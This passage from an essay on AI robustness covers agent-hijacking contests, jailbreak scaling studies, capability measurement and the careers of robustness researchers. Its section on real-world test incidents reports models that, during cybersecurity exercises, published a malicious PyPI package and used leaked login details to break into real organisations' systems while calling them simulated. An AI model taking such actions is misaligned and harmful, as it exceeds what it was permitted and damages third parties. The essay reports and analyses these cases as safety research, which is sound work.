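The people behind the contests have a stake in the results. Gray Swan sells protection against attacks like these, and the later contest's sponsors included companies whose models were being ranked. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, which made it harder to favour a particular model, but this didn't remove the sponsors' influence over the choice of scenarios.

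### Do larger models become robust by themselves?

Most of the evidence from language models suggests that they don't become robust simply by getting larger. If they did, companies would soon have less need for robustness specialists. In the contest with 1.8 million attacks, an agent's robustness had only a limited correlation with its size, its capability or the amount of computation it used to answer.

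In the later contest, attacks succeeded slightly less often on models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions, but with so few models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability.

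Experiments comparing models of different sizes have had mixed results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that size alone didn't reliably make models without safety training more robust, though adversarial training worked better on larger models. Attackers still gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), size had almost no correlation with average robustness. Larger models did worse against some attacks written in meaningful language, which the paper attributes to their better understanding of the attacker's request.

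The scoring models that developers use in training also did not become reliably more robust with size, which matters because Hendrycks feared that a powerful agent would exploit flaws in such models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested scoring models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better the larger the model was.

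Larger models may take more computation to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using the automated jailbreak method that Kolter's team and Carlini published in 2023. Breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation, but the attacks succeeded about as often. With a different attack, the increase was only 2.8-fold. The extra computation might deter a casual attacker, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could probably obtain it.

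The best evidence that larger models are more robust comes from work on images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a model with ten times as many parameters had an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. However, the "attacks" in this average include random changes and the weather and blur effects of Hendrycks's ImageNet-C, which are not tailored to the model under test. The result therefore shows that larger models handle altered images better, but it is much weaker evidence that they would withstand someone searching for their particular flaws.

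Giving a model more time to reason seems to improve robustness more consistently than making it larger. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to be more robust when they used more computation before answering. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found the same for smaller open models when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning, but more reasoning made them less robust when the attacker could see it. Most models in the later Gray Swan contest ran with reasoning turned off, so the contest's figures may understate how robust those models are in ordinary use.

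### What a robustness score leaves out

A contest like Gray Swan's measures how easily an outsider can take control of an agent. It doesn't measure how much damage the agent could then do, or what its owner or someone who stole a copy could do with it, since neither would need to trick it. Testers need to measure dangerous capability separately, and some of the most precise robustness methods are of little use for this.

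Attacks on image classifiers are unusually convenient to study. The permitted changes are exactly defined, so Wong and Kolter could calculate a guarantee that covered all of them. Successful attacks are also easy to recognize, because anyone can tell that a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda.

Robustness methods are hard to apply to biological risk because nobody can list every question an attacker might ask, or every way of combining the answers, and checking whether a model's instructions work could require dangerous laboratory experiments. Autonomous action is also difficult to test because an agent that takes thousands of steps changes its surroundings as it goes, so testers have no single input to set limits on.

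Thinking like an attacker carries over better than the mathematics of pixel perturbations. If a tester can't break a safeguard or get a dangerous result from a model, that doesn't prove that nobody can. The repeated-attempts calculation also applies to capability. A model that writes a working exploit in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. But in biology, unlike software, each check may take weeks and use up scarce materials, so a 1% success rate is much less useful to an attacker.

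Even in software, testers are finding it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research and development. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

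Part of the difficulty is that when a model passes nearly every task, the results show that its limit is high but not where it is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests at the time included few very long tasks, and for many of those the testers had estimated how long a person would need instead of timing anyone.

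Outside researchers have found other problems with the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time for time horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The time horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error in the human completion times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

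The speed of progress is better established than the level any one model has reached. This makes it harder to apply a company policy such as OpenAI's, which requires safeguards once a model reaches a given level. A time horizon also measures the length of tasks a model completes half the time, while an attacker may need only one success.

Tasks that call for judgement are harder still, because no program can mark the answers. In one METR task, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

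### Tests that reached the real world

In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, and Anthropic found the fourth in August. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

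In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

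Distribution shift may be part of the explanation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Its safety tests had a similar gap, because Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

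But distribution shift doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, Mythos 5 should have been unable to recognise the real internet, or should have changed course once it did. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps. It could apparently read the evidence correctly in isolation but not during the task.

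Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was settling on its plan and changed the evidence it was given. As the signs that its target was real got stronger, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, whatever the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

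Claude Opus 4.7 fits the distribution-shift explanation even less well, because its mistake was about permission rather than about whether its surroundings were real. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut how often the model engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%.

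In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after learning more, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed, and instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Distribution shift may help explain why Mythos 5 so readily supposed it was in a simulation, but it doesn't explain why the model continued when it had reasoned that the target might be real.

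Krueger has warned that a model may behave well because it detects a test. Mythos 5 caused harm while saying that it was being tested, so a model's judgment about whether it is in a test can distort the results in either direction.

This makes it hard to check whether newer models have improved. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only when they said their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic therefore can't tell how they would behave if the systems were real. Robustness researchers can attack a real classifier as often as they need to, but it would be irresponsible to repeat this experiment on other people's computers.

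## What did others with the same robustness background do?

Most of them never took a job concerned with catastrophic risk. Six founding works on adversarial examples and distribution shift had 27 authors and editors in total, and five of those people later took such a job. If robustness work alone were enough to make people fear a catastrophe and change jobs over it, many more would probably have moved, because the other 22 knew the same results and had often helped produce them.

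### Twenty-seven people

The choice of works depends on their influence, not on what their authors did later:

- *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), which had four editors
- *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), with eight authors
- the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues that gave adversarial examples their name, with seven
- the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which introduced the fast gradient sign method
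- *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017)
- the 2017 paper on adversarial training by Mądry and four colleagues

That makes 29 names, but Goodfellow and Szegedy each appear twice.

| Later work | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Post concerned with catastrophic risk | Carlini, Mądry, Quiñonero-Candela, Sutskever, Zaremba | 5 |
| Other safety, security or reliability research | Biggio, Corona, Giacinto, Laskov, Maiorca, Makelov, Nelson, Roli, Šrndić, Sugiyama, Wagner | 11 |
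| Building more capable models | Erhan, Fergus, Schmidt, Shlens, Szegedy, Tsipras | 6 |
| Other subjects | Bruna, Goodfellow, Lawrence, Schwaighofer, Vladu | 5 |

The first row includes anyone who has held a catastrophic-risk post, even if they have since left. The other rows are based on the main subject of each person's later jobs or publications, which could miss an advisory role or a recent change of employer. Several placements are debatable, so the count is an illustration, not an estimate of how often robustness researchers move.

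Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba are not among the ten researchers discussed earlier because both are much better known for other work.

### The authors of the 2013 Szegedy paper

Sutskever and Zaremba co-founded OpenAI two years after the paper. Sutskever spent most of the following decade making models more capable, first as the company's research director and then as its chief scientist. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike became co-leaders of Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They wrote in the announcement that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

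Their plan included automating the search for bad behaviour in a model, which they labelled "robustness". But they justified the team's urgency by how soon superintelligence might arrive, and didn't mention the fragility of image classifiers. Sutskever had seen more AI progress from the inside than almost anyone, so that progress explains his move better than concerns about robustness do.

He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. Its founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so he could also go in the table's third row.

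Much later, in March 2026, OpenAI announced that Zaremba was joining the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, as Head of AI Resilience. His essay *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas of work: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping models under human control, and studying AI's effects on young people. The first three clearly include catastrophic risk. The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when he wrote the essay, and the Foundation plans to spend a total of $25 billion on resilience and medical research.

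Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, reported that Zaremba was using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guidebook for the job. Zaremba's essay also draws on the history of public safety, comparing AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added hydrants, circuit breakers and building codes. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and says it now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

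Robustness may have had something to do with Zaremba taking the post, even though he did so thirteen years after the paper. He had returned to the subject by January 2025, about a year before he moved, as lead author of *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, one of the studies of whether extra reasoning makes models more robust. The essay doesn't mention adversarial examples, but an essay written for the Foundation would probably leave out his personal reasons anyway.

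Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow are the most informative contrasts. They are the only people who worked on both early papers about adversarial examples in image classifiers, and neither took a catastrophic-risk role.

Szegedy changed subjects within three years, and has worked since 2016 on getting neural networks to reason automatically, according to TWIML's *Christian Szegedy*. In 2016 he co-wrote DeepMath, an early demonstration that large networks could help to prove theorems. He later co-founded xAI, which builds frontier models, and left in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). TWIML lists him as chief scientist of Morph Labs, where he returned to mathematics. Although his subject is mathematics, the work could also help with safety, because a computer can check a formal proof without anyone having to trust the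 AI that wrote it.

Goodfellow moved further from the subject. He worked at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Google DeepMind, and in 2024 he co-wrote a paper on TORAX, a program that simulates the hot plasma inside a fusion reactor. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023. Signing takes little effort, but it suggests that he took the risk seriously and still chose to work on something else. Counting people in frontier-risk jobs will therefore miss some concerned researchers.

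Of the remaining coauthors on these two papers, Dumitru Erhan worked on video generation at Google, and Rob Fergus became head of Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory in 2025. Joan Bruna studies the mathematics of deep learning at New York University. Jonathon Shlens helped develop a method that automatically searches for better image networks.

### The security researchers

A few months before Szegedy and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues discovered much the same weakness while studying how criminals might evade detection. Their main target was software that scans PDF files for malware. They calculated which keywords, added to a malicious file, would most lower the score the detector used to flag malware. They only added keywords, because removing anything might have stopped the file from working. They also made the altered file more similar to files the detector classified as harmless.

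All eight authors stayed in security, and none took a catastrophic-risk role. Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli, Giorgio Giacinto and Davide Maiorca worked at Italian universities. Igino Corona worked on detecting phishing pages, and Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov broke another PDF malware detector in 2014. Blaine Nelson co-wrote a textbook, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

These researchers had watched models fail for longer than almost anyone. In 2018 Biggio and Roli published a history of the field subtitled *Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*. If seeing defences break were enough to make researchers alarmed about catastrophe, we would expect to see some sign of that alarm in this group, and we don't. One possible reason is that people in computer security, like Carlini, expect defences to fail and plan for it.

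David Wagner is an especially close comparison for Carlini because he supervised Carlini's doctorate and worked with him on a 2017 attack that defeated a well-known defence Papernot had helped design. Wagner stayed at Berkeley and later worked on protecting language models from prompt injection, which is valuable safety research but doesn't require a view about extinction.

### One paper, four other careers

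Mądry's four co-authors on the adversarial training paper had all seen the same results as he had.

Aleksandar Makelov came closest to the same move. He took up interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, and co-wrote OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The paper is about models that learn bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code, and then behave badly on unrelated questions. A company worried about losing control of its models would want to understand this. Makelov is in the second row because the research doesn't have to be about catastrophe, but under a broader definition he would be the sixth mover.

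Ludwig Schmidt's interest in robustness led him to work on building better models. He and his colleagues studied why CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, coped unusually well with distribution shift, and concluded that the main reason was its varied training data. He then helped organise DataComp, a contest in which entrants all train the same model with the same recipe and compete only on their choice of data. A good dataset makes the model both more reliable and more capable.

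Dimitris Tsipras also went to OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024. Adrian Vladu returned to the theory of algorithms and optimisation in Paris. Schmidt and Tsipras, like Mądry, had received grants from Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, so even robustness researchers with that funding didn't reliably move into frontier-risk or preparedness roles.

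Quiñonero-Candela's fellow editors on the distribution-shift book had even longer to become worried about advanced AI. Masashi Sugiyama became director of a large Japanese AI research centre and continued to study learning from imperfect or shifted data. Anton Schwaighofer worked on medical images at Microsoft. Neil Lawrence, a professor at Cambridge, published *The Atomic Human*, a book about how human intelligence differs from machine intelligence, in 2024. He has compared artificial general intelligence to an "artificial general vehicle", a single machine supposed to suit every journey. Because he finds the whole idea confused, he is unlikely to worry about it, however much he knows about distribution shift.

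### Small numbers, fame and large laboratories

Five of the 27 moved, or about 19%, but one more or one fewer mover would change that share by almost four percentage points. Even if the 27 were a random sample of robustness researchers, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 8% to 37%.

These five are far from a random sample. People who write famous papers get more job offers, including offers to run safety teams, so a smaller proportion of ordinary robustness researchers probably moved into such roles. The five also did not move independently, since Sutskever and Zaremba co-founded the company that later hired Mądry and Quiñonero-Candela.

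Working at OpenAI separates the movers from the rest much better than any of the six works does:

| | Took a catastrophic-risk post | Did not | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at OpenAI at some point | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Never worked there | 1 | 19 | 5% |

Only Goodfellow, Makelov and Tsipras worked there without taking a frontier-risk or preparedness role. Carlini is the one person who moved from elsewhere, and he went to Anthropic.

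Part of this gap is built into the comparison, since few universities have catastrophic-risk posts. People who already worry about powerful AI may also be more likely to join a frontier company, while others may become worried after joining because they see new models early. Or the company may need someone to run a team and choose a person it already employs. These are versions of the concern-first, progress and recruitment explanations, respectively. None of them gives robustness research a special role in causing the worry.

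People who built language models made similar moves. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 had 31 authors, and six of them, also about 19%, co-founded Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI largely over safety. The comparison is unfair because GPT-3 came from a company where many people already talked about AI risk, and because Anthropic builds frontier models as well as studying their dangers. Still, it shows that a group can have a high rate of such moves without a background in robustness.

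### How worried are other AI researchers?

Concern about extinction is common enough in machine learning that we should expect some robustness researchers to share it, whatever their work had taught them. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the 27 were typical, about 10 to 14 of them would also put the chance at 10% or more, at least twice as many as took catastrophic-risk posts.

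One version of the question asked for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Before the event, which was held at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question, and the mean was 50.5%. The wording and date differed, and people who choose to attend a discussion of existential risk are a poor guide to what the profession thinks.

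The surveys also complicate the explanation that rapid progress prompted the moves, because progress made the typical researcher expect powerful AI sooner without making them more pessimistic about how it would turn out. In 2022, researchers estimated that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, their estimate was 2047. Yet the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. Progress could still have prompted some of the moves, since a 5% risk feels more urgent when it is 13 years closer.

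These figures may overstate the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers received invitations, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich declined after reading the questions, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Hendrycks, who founded an organisation to reduce the risk of extinction, had worked with Dietterich on ImageNet-C and Outlier Exposure, which are among Hendrycks's best-known robustness research.

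AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, answers part of this criticism in its *FAQ*. Four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%, which makes it less likely that one loaded phrase created the result. This doesn't rule out the possibility that sceptics like Dietterich were less willing to respond, though Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they checked.

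A newer and larger survey seems at first to contradict theirs. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives a fuller breakdown:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
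|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The categories also depend on judgement, since Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand. Fear of an AI-assisted pandemic might count as malicious use, which is much closer to what Mądry's team worked on than a machine uprising is.

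At the 3.4% rate, we would expect about one of the 27 to name existential risk as their greatest worry. Five took frontier-risk or preparedness posts, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because Kolter and Carlini have both shown that a person can hold such a post while worrying more about other dangers.

Both surveys predate the break-ins and cyber-capable models of 2026. By July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Dawn Song, who has also done well-known research on adversarial examples, supported the statement. Like Carlini, she cited what models can now do, in her case agents that can find and exploit real software flaws. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026)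 reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Wanting a slowdown is different from expecting extinction, but the result makes concern look even less peculiar to one specialty.

Familiarity with the arguments may matter more than specialty. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least concerned tended to know the least about the main ideas in AI safety. This could be because learning the ideas causes concern, or because people who find the subject far-fetched may never read about it. A better test of whether robustness research itself affects concern would compare researchers from different specialties within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent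 which area of AI they had worked in longest, so their data might allow this comparison if enough robustness researchers answered.
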